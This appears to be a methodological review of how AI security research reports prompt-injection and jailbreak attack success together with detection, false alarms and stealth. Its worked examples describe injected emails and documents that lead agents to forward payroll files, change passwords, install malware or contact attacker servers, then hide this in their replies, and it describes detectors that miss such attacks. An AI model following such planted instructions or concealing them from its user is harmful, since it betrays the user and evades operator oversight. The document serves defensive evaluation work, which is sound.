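# Reporting attack success and detection together in AI security research

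## What success, stealth and detection mean in an attack test

In an attack test, researchers try to make a language model, or a product built around one, do something its developer or user does not want. Papers usually first report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals or attempts that succeed. Whether anyone noticed the attack is a separate result. A company defending such a product needs both results, because an attack that works one time in ten and always sets off an alarm is a different problem from one that works just as often and leaves no trace.

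Most attacks in this literature are jailbreaks or indirect prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak in *Adversarial Machine Learning* as an attack through the prompt that aims to get around the restrictions on a model's output. For example, a user might coax a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon even though its developer trained it to refuse.

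Indirect prompt injection mostly concerns agents, meaning language models that act through tools such as mail, files, a browser or a bank account. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent what they spent in March. The agent calls a banking tool, reads the transactions and adds them up. If an outsider has planted an instruction in one of the transaction records to change the user's password, the agent may follow it. Models take in instructions and data through the same channel, as NIST points out, so a third party who can edit what an agent reads can give it instructions. The person harmed is often the user.

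### One email, five questions

Suppose an office manager asks her mail assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, contains text meant to make the assistant forward the firm's payroll file to an outside address.

The stranger is the attacker. The target system is the assistant as the firm runs it, including the model, its tools and any filters around it. The attacker's goal is for the payroll file to arrive at that address, and an attempt is one run of the assistant with one such email. The office manager is the user. The firm's IT staff, who run the assistant and would have to clean up after an attack, are the operator.

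The judge and the detector are easy to confuse. The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether the attack succeeded. It is part of the experiment and has access to the attacker's goal and the full record of the run. The detector is part of the defence. It is a filter, classifier or monitor that flags inputs, outputs or actions as malicious, without advance information about whether there is an attack. The names used in papers don't reliably show which is which. One defence tested in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) is called "LLMJudge", but it is a detector because it reviews an agent's proposed actions and can stop them.

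Once the assistant has finished, there are at least five yes-or-no questions to ask about the run:

- Did the payroll file go to the outside address?
- Did a filter flag the email on its way in?
- Did a monitor flag the act of forwarding?
- Did the assistant's reply mention to the office manager that a file had gone out?
- Did the IT staff get an alert?

The same run can be both a successful attack and, strictly speaking, a detected one. For example, a filter might flag the email in a log that nobody reads, while the assistant forwards the file and returns an ordinary summary of the morning's mail.

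Measuring attack success requires a careful rule. Shaw scored the same 258 recorded attack runs in two ways. The attack success rate (ASR) was 21.7% when a run counted as a success if the agent used the tool the attacker wanted. It was 1.2% when the agent also had to use the attacker's arguments, such as the right address. Under the looser rule, if the attacker wanted the agent to use its email tool, an assistant that emailed a colleague at the office manager's request would count as compromised.

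Checking that the agent completed the user's task doesn't show whether an attack failed. An agent can summarize the user's mail well and still move the payroll file for an attacker. *SIR* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate a computer, reports that its attack reached the attacker's goal in 60% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, and that in 54% of attempts the agent also completed the user's task.

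Whether the user finds out depends mostly on the final reply, since users tend to read that part. Lee and colleagues therefore give each run two flags, one for whether the injection succeeded and one for whether the reply reveals it. A success is overt if the reply reveals it and covert if it does not. A program can often check whether an action took place, but checking for disclosure requires interpreting the reply, so they use a language model as judge.

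In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) divided the judging similarly in a public attack competition. Each scenario fixed a harmless user task, a place for the injection and a harmful target action. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, a program checked the action, a language model scored the reply, and an attack had to pass both. Success in those scenarios therefore includes some concealment, so it is stricter than success in a test that checks only the action.

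In the same competition, the success rate depends on whether the unit is an attempt or a submission. Participants made 271,588 distinct attempts. They could see the agent's response before choosing whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 3.2% of attempts (the figure the paper's ASR corresponds to) or 12.8% of submissions.

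### A hundred attempts in one table

Suppose researchers now run the payroll attack 100 times, varying the email, with an input filter that records its flags but stops nothing. The counts, again invented, might come out like this:

| | Filter flagged the email | Filter did not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| File forwarded | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| File not forwarded | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

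The ASR is 30%, from the row of forwarded files, and the detection rate is 50%, from the column of flagged emails. The undetected success rate, the share of all attempts that succeed without being flagged by a named observer, is 20%. It can't be calculated from the other two rates alone.

A report needs to name the observer because the table depends on who is observing. If the columns recorded whether the office manager learned of the forwarding from the reply, the row totals would stay the same, but the counts in the four cells would change.

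Each rate needs a clearly stated denominator, because the 20 unflagged successes are 20% of all attempts, two thirds of the successes and 40% of the unflagged emails. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a "pass rate", the share of harmful cases that neither the input filter nor the output filter flags. This rate includes attacks that got past the filters but failed, so its nearest counterpart in the table is the 50 unflagged emails. The paper also proposes counting a jailbreak as successful only if it gets past both filters and produces the harmful output, which corresponds to the 20 unflagged successes.

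Real data in this form is uncommon. In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) built a detector from traps, including fake tools that no legitimate task would use. They define ASR and detection rate separately, noting that an alarm can sound on an attack that did not fully succeed. In 512 attempts on agents running GPT-4o-mini, the detector raised an alarm on 35.6%, or about 182. It caught 117 of 129 successful attacks. Subtraction gives the rest of the table: 12 successes went unflagged (2.3% of attempts), roughly 65 alarms sounded on failed attacks, and roughly 318 attacks failed without an alarm. The detection rate is therefore 36% over all attempts and 91% over the successful ones.

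The 129 successes in 512 attempts give an ASR of 25%, but elsewhere the same paper gives GPT-4o-mini an ASR of 10.0% without any defence, also over 512 runs. The mismatch is larger for GPT-5-mini, which has 125 successes, all caught, in one place and an ASR of 0.0% in the other. These figures must use two different counts of success. The 2.3% is also uncertain until we know which count the 129 belongs to.

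In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) calculated the joint figure differently, running the same injections once through the detectors and once through undefended models, then matching the results item by item. Against the open model Qwen2.5-7B, 41% of the injections worked. About 26% of all the injections both worked and went unflagged by ProtectAI-v2, a publicly released detector.

### False alarms and lost work

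All hundred emails were attacks, so the table doesn't show how often the filter raises false alarms. To measure that, the researchers have to run the filter on harmless mail as well. A detector's true-positive rate (TPR), also called the detection rate, is the share of attacks it flags. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases it flags.

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag, called the operating point. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless mail, so TPR and FPR rise together. A TPR quoted without its FPR is close to meaningless, since a filter that flags everything has a TPR of 100%. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the documentation for a commercial filter, describes three confidence settings that customers can choose from. The setting that requires the strongest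 evidence flags only near-certain violations and has a very low risk of false positives, while the one that requires the least flags anything slightly suspicious and has a high risk.

A threshold's detection and false-alarm rates also depend on the kind of text the detector screens. Biswas set the threshold of ProtectAI-v2 so that it flagged 1% of harmless standalone prompts, and at that threshold it caught about 45% of the attacks in the same collection. On emails and tables, the same threshold flagged 40% of the harmless documents and only about a third of those containing injections.

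Precision is the share of a detector's alerts that are real attacks, which matters day to day to the IT staff who handle those alerts. It depends heavily on prevalence, the share of traffic that is malicious. Say a filter has a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 1%, and that ten of the firm's next 10,000 emails are attacks. The filter flags five attacks and about 100 harmless emails, so roughly one alert in 21 is real. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases, like the 417 harmful prompts and 417 harmless counterparts that Xin and colleagues assembled, the same filter would have a precision of 98%, only because attacks are far more common there than in the firm's email.

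Utility is how well the system still does its ordinary work with the defence switched on. In one of Shaw's comparisons, with no defence, one of 43 attacks succeeded against a recent OpenAI model, and the agent failed four of 52 harmless tasks. With the LLMJudge defence on, one attack still succeeded and the agent failed six tasks. Two extra failures are weak evidence that the defence reduced utility, but the comparison showed no security gain to offset them.

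Measuring utility also helps researchers avoid mistaking an incapable agent for a secure one. Another model in the same study, qwen2.5-coder:7b, could not produce a valid tool call in any of ten trivial tasks. Such an agent will hardly ever forward a payroll file, so Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable instead of crediting it with a low ASR.

### Three meanings of "stealth"

Papers call an attack stealthy when its input looks ordinary, when a detector misses it, or when nobody tells the person affected. These are different properties, so a test that measures one does not measure the others.

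Stealth can mean that the input looks ordinary. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, uses the word this way. It counts malicious instructions as more covert when they are placed inside harmless task material, though this often weakens the attack. Stealth in this sense is a property of the planted text, so a tester could assess it before running any agent.

*A detector misses the attack.* In this sense, stealth is relative to a particular detector and its operating point. An email that gets past one filter may set off another, or the same filter with a lower threshold.

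*A person is not told.* Lee and colleagues call this covert success, and it depends on what the agent writes at the end of the run. The office manager asked for a summary so that she would not have to read the mail. If the summary leaves out the attack, she will not know about it, however conspicuous the stranger's email is.

The clearest evidence that an attack can look ordinary to people without evading a detector, and the reverse, comes from work on images. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) examined attacks that alter a picture so that a classifier mislabels it. It scored stealth against automatic detection separately from stealth against human inspection, which it measured with a survey of 127 people. The SimBA-DCT attack did well with the human viewers, but a simple detector caught 47% of its images without a false alarm. A related attack, SimBA,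 did well against the detector and poorly with people.

Something similar happens with text. Biswas gave detectors mildly worded instructions that override a model's task, with no surrounding document to hide them. Prompt-Guard-2, a detector from Meta, gave them an average attack probability of 0.001. It seems to respond to harmful wording, which these instructions lacked. ProtectAI-v2 scored such instructions at 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside a harmless document, so for that detector the surrounding document did help the attack avoid detection.

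### Blocking an attack or only recording it

When a detector flags an attack, it can block the attack or log it and let it proceed. Commercial products offer this choice as a setting. Google Cloud's filter has an "Inspect only" mode, which logs a violation without stopping the request, and an "Inspect and block" mode. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls the two options "Detect" and "Block", and recommends the detect mode for testing a filter before it can affect customers.

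Whether a filter only records suspected attacks or blocks them changes the results of a test, even when the detector stays the same. In the table above, the filter only recorded, so ten attempts could be both flagged and successful. If it had been blocking, those ten emails would never have reached the assistant. The ASR would have dropped from 30% to 20%, and every remaining success would be one the filter missed. A paper that gives an ASR "with the filter on" therefore has to state whether the filter was recording or blocking.

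False positives also have different effects depending on whether the system logs or blocks. A wrong flag in a log wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, whereas a wrong block keeps a real customer's message from the office manager. A record made after the payroll file has leaked is useful only if someone sees it in time to warn staff or change account details. Google Cloud's inspect-only mode is of no use with logging turned off, according to its documentation. A filter can stop the email without alerting the IT staff to the attempt, which is why Shaw argues that an evaluation should also check whether the operator hears about blocked attacks.

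Research papers tend to measure either how well a system prevents attacks or how well it detects them, depending on which job the system does. Rassul and Rashid decline to rank their detector, AgentShield, against MELON and PromptArmor on the main result, because the results for those two measure how far they reduce attack success, while AgentShield's measures the share of successful attacks it catches.

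## Surveys of what published papers report

Existing reviews of this literature each cover one part of it, such as how jailbreak papers judge success, how researchers test detectors, or the drawbacks of a group of defences. The table below therefore compares how individual papers report success and detection, using ten attack and defence papers from 2025 and 2026 on jailbreaks, injections and agents. The selection favours papers that spell out their definitions, especially where those definitions disagree, so the table can show how much the meaning of "attack success rate" can differ between papers. It is not a systematic review and cannot show how common any practice is.

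### What counts as a successful attack

Jailbreak papers normally count an attack as successful when a judge decides that the model gave a harmful answer. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for each of 200 harmful questions, listing the items and steps a useful answer would need, and a language model checks how many of them the answer contains. The best attack scores only about 30% on this benchmark, while earlier benchmarks put some attacks above 90%. These figures are not directly comparable, because GuidedBench averages the share of checklist points. An attack that extracted a third of the points on every question would score 33%, but a yes-or-no judge might count all of those answers as successes, or none of them.

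The choice of judge can greatly change the measured ASR for the same attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks written in low-resource languages, which have little text for a model to learn from. The mean ASR was 96.0% when the answers were judged by keyword matching and 2.7% when they were judged by a language model.

In tests on agents, success usually means that the agent took a harmful action. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), for example, uses AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. A program checks whether the attacker's action took place. Some AgentDojo attacks, however, only try to stop the agent from finishing its work. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) point out in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* that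 the benchmark counts these attacks as successful exactly when the agent fails the user's task. It therefore counts an attack as successful even when the agent fails for an unrelated reason.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested models on writing industrial paperwork, such as safety data sheets, with malicious instructions planted in the prompt or the source document. A program searched each output for a marker meant to show that the model had obeyed. It found one in 1,953 of 3,000 outputs, an ASR of 65.1%, though the denominator is a little uncertain because the described design would give 4,500 runs. The program checked nothing else in the output, so it could not record whether a model had also detected the attack. In one run, Claude Sonnet warned that a document contained a suspicious confidential reference but quoted the reference in the warning, so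 the run was both a leak and a detection.

*AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) uses the loosest definition, counting an attack as successful if the prompt gets past the defence, whether or not a model then obeys it. The "victim" is a set of rules imitating an email assistant, rather than a model, with up to three layers of filtering. With the filters off, every prompt gets through, so all ten categories of attack have an ASR of 100%.

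Two other results in AttackEval should be read with caution. The highest ASR in its abstract, 97.6%, is for prompts that combine obfuscation with emotional appeals, but Wang calculated this figure instead of measuring it. The formula treats the two techniques as independent chances of getting through and adds a bonus of 4 to 14 percentage points. A real filter would check the whole prompt and might catch either technique. The second result is that 19 of 25 obfuscated prompts passed the strongest filter, but only 18 passed the one below it. This can't happen if the strongest filter is the weaker one with a further check added, as Wang describes it.

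*SelfGrader* (2026), which presents a filter against jailbreaks, uses "ASR" more narrowly, for the share of attempts that get past both the filter and the model. The hundred payroll emails in the previous section would have an ASR of 30% under the rule most agent benchmarks use, 50% under AttackEval's rule and 20% under SelfGrader's.

Other papers use different names for the measure that AttackEval reports as 50%. *SoK* (2025), a review of jailbreak filters, and SelfGrader call it the pass-guardrail rate. *PromptSleuth* (2025), which presents an injection detector, calls it the false-negative rate (FNR), the share of attacks the detector misses. Wang modelled the strongest filter in AttackEval on PromptSleuth, so in PromptSleuth's terms Wang's main result would be an error rate of the detector.

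### What counts as stealth

AttackEval gives each prompt a stealth score between 0 and 1, using this formula:

Stealth(p) = 0.5 · min(ln(p)/20, 1) + 0.5 · (1 − kw_density(p))

Here p is the prompt and kw_density is the density of obvious injection keywords in it. The paper does not define ln(p), and a prompt has no logarithm. If ln(p) is a misprint for the prompt's length, any prompt of 20 words (or 20 characters) gets full marks on the first half of the score. If it means the logarithm of the length, a prompt of 1,000 words gets about a third of the marks for that half. On either reading, a longer prompt counts as stealthier, at least up to a limit. A block of encoded gibberish would also score well because it contains no suspicious keywords, even though the office manager would notice it at once.

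Wang reports a correlation of 0.71 between this score and success against the strongest filter, and concludes that natural-sounding attacks are harder to catch. That may be true, but the score doesn't measure how natural a prompt sounds.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) treats stealth as a property of the agent's behaviour. The agent answers a user's question from a collection of documents, one of which contains a hidden instruction to install malware. The paper measures stealth with the Follow Step Ratio, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the user's task correctly. For the most effective prompt, the ASR was 0.778 and the agent carried out the user's task correctly in every attempt (a ratio of 1.000).

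The printed definition of the ratio can't be right, because it counts runs in which the agent performed only the intended operations, which excludes any run that installed malware. The surrounding text makes clear that the ratio measures whether the agent completed the user's task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports much the same quantity as "utility under attack", treating it as a measure of the agent's usefulness rather than the attacker's stealth. Completing the task doesn't guarantee that the reply conceals the attack, although Lupinacci and colleagues say that the replies in their tests showed no sign of it.

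They used another measure, the malware identification rate, for attacks typed directly into the prompt, where there is no user task to complete. It is the share of attempts in which the model recognises the prompt as malicious. Five models recognised the malware and ran it anyway.

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring covert success as Lee and colleagues do. An attack succeeds if the agent sends a request to the attacker's server, which happened in 423 of 480 runs. The reply to the user looked harmless in 95% of those successes, so in roughly 84% of all runs the attack succeeded and the reply looked harmless.

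The paper also reports a "false positive rate" of 0%, meaning that the agent never contacted the attacker's server in 120 runs on harmless pages. No detector was involved. Lan and colleagues also measured how visible the leak is in network traffic, but their figures contain an error. When the attack spread the secret over several requests, they found sensitive data in the first request in 26.3% of runs and somewhere in the first three requests in 15.8%. The second figure can't be lower than the first, because the first three requests include the first one.

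### Ten papers side by side

The table adds three defence or competition papers to those above. *PromptArmor* (2025) presents a filter for agents. The other two, described in the previous section, cover Rassul and Rashid's trap-based detector and the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. A dash under "Attempts" means that the paper's definition of its rate doesn't specify a number of attempts.

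| Paper | What counts as success | Denominator | Attempts | Stealth or detection | FPR | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (jailbreaks) | Share of checklist points in the answer | 200 questions | – | No | No | No separate defence |
| *SelfGrader* (jailbreaks) | Gets past filter and model | Jailbreak attempts | – | Share passing the filter | Yes | Main test uses published prompts |
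| Wang (injection) | Prompt passes the filter | 25 prompts per category | One per prompt | Score from the prompt's text | No | No |
| Watson and colleagues (injection) | Marker in the output | 3,000 runs | – | No | No | No separate defence |
| *PromptSleuth* (injection) | Main results count missed attacks instead | Attack prompts | – | FNR | Yes | Main test uses a fixed benchmark |
| *PromptArmor* (agents) | Attacker's task done in AgentDojo | AgentDojo attack cases | – | FNR | Yes | Yes, tuned with feedback from the defended agent |
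| Lupinacci and colleagues (agents) | Malware runs at least once | 18 models | Up to 18 per model | Follow Step Ratio or malware identification rate | No | No |
| Lan and colleagues (agents) | Request reaches attacker's server | 480 runs | 30 runs per set-up | Share of successes with a harmless reply | Not for a detector | No |
| Dziemian and colleagues (agents) | Harmful action and, in most scenarios, a reply that conceals it | 271,588 attempts | Unlimited | Part of the success rule | No | Attackers could revise after each reply |
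| Rassul and Rashid (agents) | Attacker's action carried out | 512 runs per model | One run per case and model | Alarms, over all attempts and over successes | 0 of 485 runs | Yes, at three levels of knowledge |

All four papers that present a defence report a false positive rate (FPR), and none of the other six reports one for a detector. This is understandable, since an attack paper often has no detector to test, but the papers with the most striking attacks therefore give the least information about how many false positives would come with detecting them.

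The FPR can reverse the assessment of a detector. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long documents, tested nine detectors on paper reviewing. Four missed no attacks, but three of those flagged every harmless input and the fourth flagged 75% of them. The benchmark reports error rates for detectors but an ASR for preventive defences, so its results can't rank one kind against the other. Its code-review task also shows why an ASR needs a baseline, since the "attack success rate" was between 11% and 29% even with no attack present.

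PromptArmor has the most complete row, with FPR, FNR, utility and ASR for the same attacks, including ones that a search program tuned against the defended agent. Rassul and Rashid also report both adaptive tests and an FPR, but they measured the FPR on only one of their four models.

Interpreting a success rate requires knowing both its denominator and the number of attempts allowed. The 94.4% in the abstract of *The Dark Side of LLMs* means that 17 of 18 models failed at least once in up to 18 attempts each (six prompts, each run up to three times). An "at least once" rate can be high even when the rate per attempt is low. In the competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of attempts, but at least once in every scenario. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports both an ordinary ASR and Success@N, the share of test cases in which at least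 one of N attempts works.

### What earlier reviews cover

GuidedBench contains the most useful survey for jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues listed the question sets and judges of 37 jailbreak studies published since 2022. At least 16 of the 37 counted an answer as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals, though most of these also used another judge. The studies that used a language model as judge chose different models, from Vicuna-13B to GPT-4. The survey therefore shows that jailbreak papers often measured success differently from one another, but it doesn't record whether they tested a detector. Huang and colleagues also selected studies for their citations or place of publication, which favours older work, so the survey is weak evidence of practice in 2026.

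Abbasi and colleagues searched two literature databases up to September 2026 for studies of detectors that look for hijacked or abnormal behaviour in the record of an agent's actions, and audited eleven evaluations. In test sets that mixed normal and bad cases, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16.5% and 86.3% of the cases. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share.

Precision depends on the share of attacks in the test set, so the papers' precision figures can't be compared. A detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% would have a precision of 99% on the test set with the highest share of attacks and 78% on the one with the lowest. A reader can correct for this when a paper gives both TPR and FPR, but not when it gives only precision or a score calculated from it.

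Only four of the eleven evaluations included a measure that covers more than one operating point, and six did not test on data from a second benchmark or source. Only one, of a detector called Praetor, tested adaptive attackers. Abbasi and colleagues say that their audit is not a systematic review and may have missed relevant detectors. It does not include Rassul and Rashid's detector, for example, which faced adaptive attacks in 1,728 runs. The eleven evaluations are also mixed, since one studies procedural errors instead of attacks and another reports no numbers. The share that tested adaptive attackers, one in eleven, is therefore a poor estimate for the field.

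According to *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the published figures for ready-made injection detectors such as ProtectAI-v2 come from private test sets that outsiders can't check.

In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) reviewed the false-positive rates reported for six defences for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI applications to tools. They checked each figure against the full paper. Three of the six papers gave a usable rate, two gave none, and one gave rates only for its attack-testing tool. One of the usable rates ranged from 0.5% to 38.9% depending on the threshold, and another from 2.35% to 29.41% depending on the underlying model. An earlier version of one paper had mislabelled the share of harmless requests that got through as its false-positive rate, giving values above 90%.

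Their audit of their own system shows that the false positive rate also depends on what counts as a flag. The system can allow a request, block it or refer it to a person. In one configuration, the false positive rate was 11.70% if referrals count as flags and 1.51% if only blocks do. The system referred 68.5% of the test traffic, so this choice determines how most of its decisions are scored. A review of six papers on one protocol can't show how common such problems are, but it does show that checking the full text is important.

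*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares seven defences that restrict what an agent may do instead of trying to recognise malicious text. Its table has a column for cost, but only the entries for CaMeL and RTBAS give one. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). RTBAS lost about 2% of utility. The entry for Progent gives attack success rates instead, and the other four give no figure. The table has no column for false alarms, although these defences can wrongly block a legitimate action, and such an error would show up only as a lost task.

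The abstract also says that researchers had tested all seven only on fixed sets of attacks. The body of the paper describes at least a partial exception, since Progent's developers had built adaptive attacks against one part of their own system. A reader who relied on the abstract alone would count none of the seven as tested with adaptive attacks.

The main comparison on concealment is in the competition paper, where Dziemian and colleagues listed eight earlier security benchmarks for agents, including AgentDojo, InjecAgent and WASP. None of the eight required an attack to stay hidden from the user. This is hardly a defect in AgentHarm and Agent-SafetyBench, because they don't test indirect injection. In AgentHarm, the user makes the harmful request, so there is nobody to hide it from. It is a real gap in the other six, which count an attack that the agent openly reports to its user the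 same as one it never mentions. The comparison covers only what each benchmark requires for success, so researchers who kept the agents' replies could still score them for concealment.

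## What separate success and detection rates leave unknown

Several of the papers compared above report an attack success rate (ASR) and a detection rate separately. A defender usually wants to know what share of attempts succeed undetected. The two rates rarely determine that share exactly, and the range they leave is often wide enough to be consistent with both an excellent detector and a useless one.

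### The range that two rates allow

Call the ASR a and the detection rate d, both over the same attempts, and call the undetected success rate u. The highest possible u is a, which happens if the detector misses every successful attempt. But u can't exceed 1 − d either, because only that share of attempts went unflagged. For the lowest possible u, imagine that the detector's flags land on successful attempts first. If d is at least as large as a, the flags can cover every success and u can be zero. If d is smaller, the flags run out, and at least a − d of the attempts succeed unflagged. So:

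max(0, a − d) ≤ u ≤ min(a, 1 − d)

These limits are standard probability theory. The worked examples from here on are original calculations, except where they name a source.

| | ASR | Detection rate | Undetected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 60% | 90% | 0% to 10% |
| Attack B | 20% | 10% | 10% to 20% |

Attack B succeeds undetected at least as often as attack A, however the flags and successes overlap, because A's highest possible rate of undetected success equals B's lowest. A paper that led with the ASR would nevertheless present A as three times as dangerous as B. Whether B is worse overall depends on what happens after an attempt is flagged. If flags only go into a log that nobody reads, A is worse, because it leaks 60 payroll files in 100 attempts and B leaks 20.

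The width of the range is the smallest of a, 1 − a, d and 1 − d. The two rates therefore nearly determine u when either of them is near 0% or 100%. The range is widest when both are 50%, where u could be anything from 0% to 50%. In the invented payroll test, with an ASR of 30% and a detection rate of 50%, the range runs from 0% to 30%, and we need the counts in the table to find the actual value of 20%.

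For Rassul and Rashid's trap-based detector on GPT-4o-mini, the two rates alone are consistent with any value from 0% to 25%. The paper's counts give 2.3%, subject to the doubt about them described earlier.

Even the range can't be calculated when a paper reports ASR for one set of attacks and the detection rate for another. And if the detector was blocking attacks during the test, the ASR already counts those attacks as failures, so reducing the ASR by the detection rate would count the detector's effect twice.

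### Multiplying the rates

The share of attempts that succeed without being flagged, u, equals the ASR times the share of all attempts that went unflagged, u = a × (1 − d), only if success and detection are independent, meaning that the detector flags successful attempts exactly as often as failed ones. Under that assumption, u is 6% for attack A and 18% for attack B, but there is seldom a good reason to expect the assumption to hold.

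In the payroll test, the filter flagged 10 of the 30 emails that worked and 40 of the 70 that didn't. This means 20% of all the emails worked without being flagged, but the shortcut gives 15%. An input filter could easily behave like this, because crude wording might both set off the filter and fail to persuade the assistant, while better-written emails would be more likely to evade the filter and be obeyed.

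The shortcut tends to overestimate undetected success when a monitor watches the agent's actions, because there is little to detect when the agent ignores the injection. For Rassul and Rashid's detector, the shortcut gives an undetected success rate of 16%, about seven times the rate calculated from the counts. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained likewise flagged 77% of hijacked runs but only 22% of failed attacks.

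If a paper also reports the detection rate among successful attempts, readers can exactly calculate u, the share of all attempts that succeed undetected, without assuming that success and detection are independent. They multiply the ASR by the share of successful attempts that were not flagged.

### Detection at a fixed false-positive rate

If the filter also flags 10% of harmless mail, its 10% detection rate for attack B is no better than flagging emails at random.

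Researchers usually make detection rates comparable by fixing the false-positive rate (FPR) at a low value and reporting the true-positive rate (TPR) there. They run the detector on harmless cases, find the threshold at which it flags, say, 1% of them, and then measure the share of attacks it flags at that threshold, which is the TPR at 1% FPR.

Measuring detection at a low, fixed false positive rate (FPR) can make a detector look much weaker than it does at its default setting. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, tested PromptGuard, an early injection detector from Meta. At the default threshold, it caught 22.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs. With the threshold raised until the FPR was about 1%, it caught 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% at the same FPR in its own evaluation, which shows that detection rates at the same FPR aren't comparable if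 they come from different test data.

Many papers instead summarise a detector by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. The AUC covers every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. In the same tests, PromptGuard had a higher AUC than InjecGuard, 0.874 against 0.765, but at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) InjecGuard caught more attacks, 20.4% against 12.8%. Jacob and colleagues conclude that InjecGuard is better at low FPRs, but such a claim needs to specify the rate, because at 0.1% FPR PromptGuard caught more attacks, 9.4% against 6.6%.

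Detection rates also depend on who picks the threshold and on what data. Jacob and colleagues chose theirs on the same data they used for scoring, and say they should have used a separate set. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, also reports TPR at 1% FPR and notes that choosing the threshold on the test data makes detectors look better than they are. A firm has to set its threshold before it sees the mail, and the FPR it gets may be far from the one it aimed for. In Biswas's example, described earlier, a threshold flagged 1% of harmless prompts but 40% of harmless documents.

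*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea from the attacker's side, to altered images that must fool a classifier and get past a detector. Its measure, SR@N, is the share of attacks that do both when the detector's threshold gives an FPR of N%, so it is an undetected success rate at a stated operating point.

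Bryniarski and colleagues point out that an SR@5 of 94% could come from an attack that fools the classifier 94% of the time and never sets off the detector, or from one that always fools the classifier but sets off the detector 6% of the time. For a defender who acts on every flag, the two attacks do the same damage.

For the office manager's mail assistant, the equivalent would be the share of injected emails that get the payroll file sent out and pass a filter set to flag 1% of harmless mail. The choice of N would need some thought. Bryniarski and colleagues used 5% because many earlier papers on image detectors did, and 50% as an extreme upper limit. A mail filter with an FPR of 5% would flag 500 of every 10,000 harmless emails.

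### How many alerts are real

Precision would still be low with a better filter than the one in the earlier example, which had a TPR of only 50%. With a TPR of 90%, the same FPR of 1% and the same one attack per thousand emails, a filter would flag 90 attacks and 999 harmless emails in every 100,000, so about 8% of its alerts would be real.

The general formula follows from the same counting. Writing π for prevalence:

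precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The top line is the share of all traffic that the filter correctly flags as attacks, and the bottom line is the share it flags for any reason.

When attacks are rare, lowering the FPR can raise precision much more than raising the TPR. If the filter in the example caught every attack, its precision would rise only from 8% to 9%. If it kept its TPR of 90% and cut its FPR to 0.1%, its precision would rise to 47%. Precision depends only on prevalence and the ratio of TPR to FPR, so a reader who knows how many times more often a detector flags attacks than harmless cases can calculate its precision at any prevalence. For one detector in *PIDS-Bench*, that ratio is about 75, so its precision is 89% when one input in ten is an attack and 7% when one in a thousand is.

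Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about intrusion detection software. His example is a site with a few dozen users that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so only 20 of the million records show signs of an intrusion. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, it needs an FPR of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At an FPR of one in 1,000, about 2% are real. Axelsson calls the share of alarms that are real the "Bayesian detection rate". This is precision, though the name is easy to confuse with the ordinary detection rate.

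Axelsson says that the number of intrusions was an assumption, and defenders of AI agents don't know that number for their own systems either. Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks to be a small and unknown share of agent sessions. In the 1999 paper, Axelsson remarks that a site where 30% or more of the activity was hostile would have a serious problem. The audit by Abbasi and colleagues described earlier found that many test sets for agent detectors are well above 30% hostile.

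How many false alarms people will tolerate is also uncertain. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the longer journal version published in 2000, Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. Even the improved filter, with 47% precision, falls slightly short of that standard.

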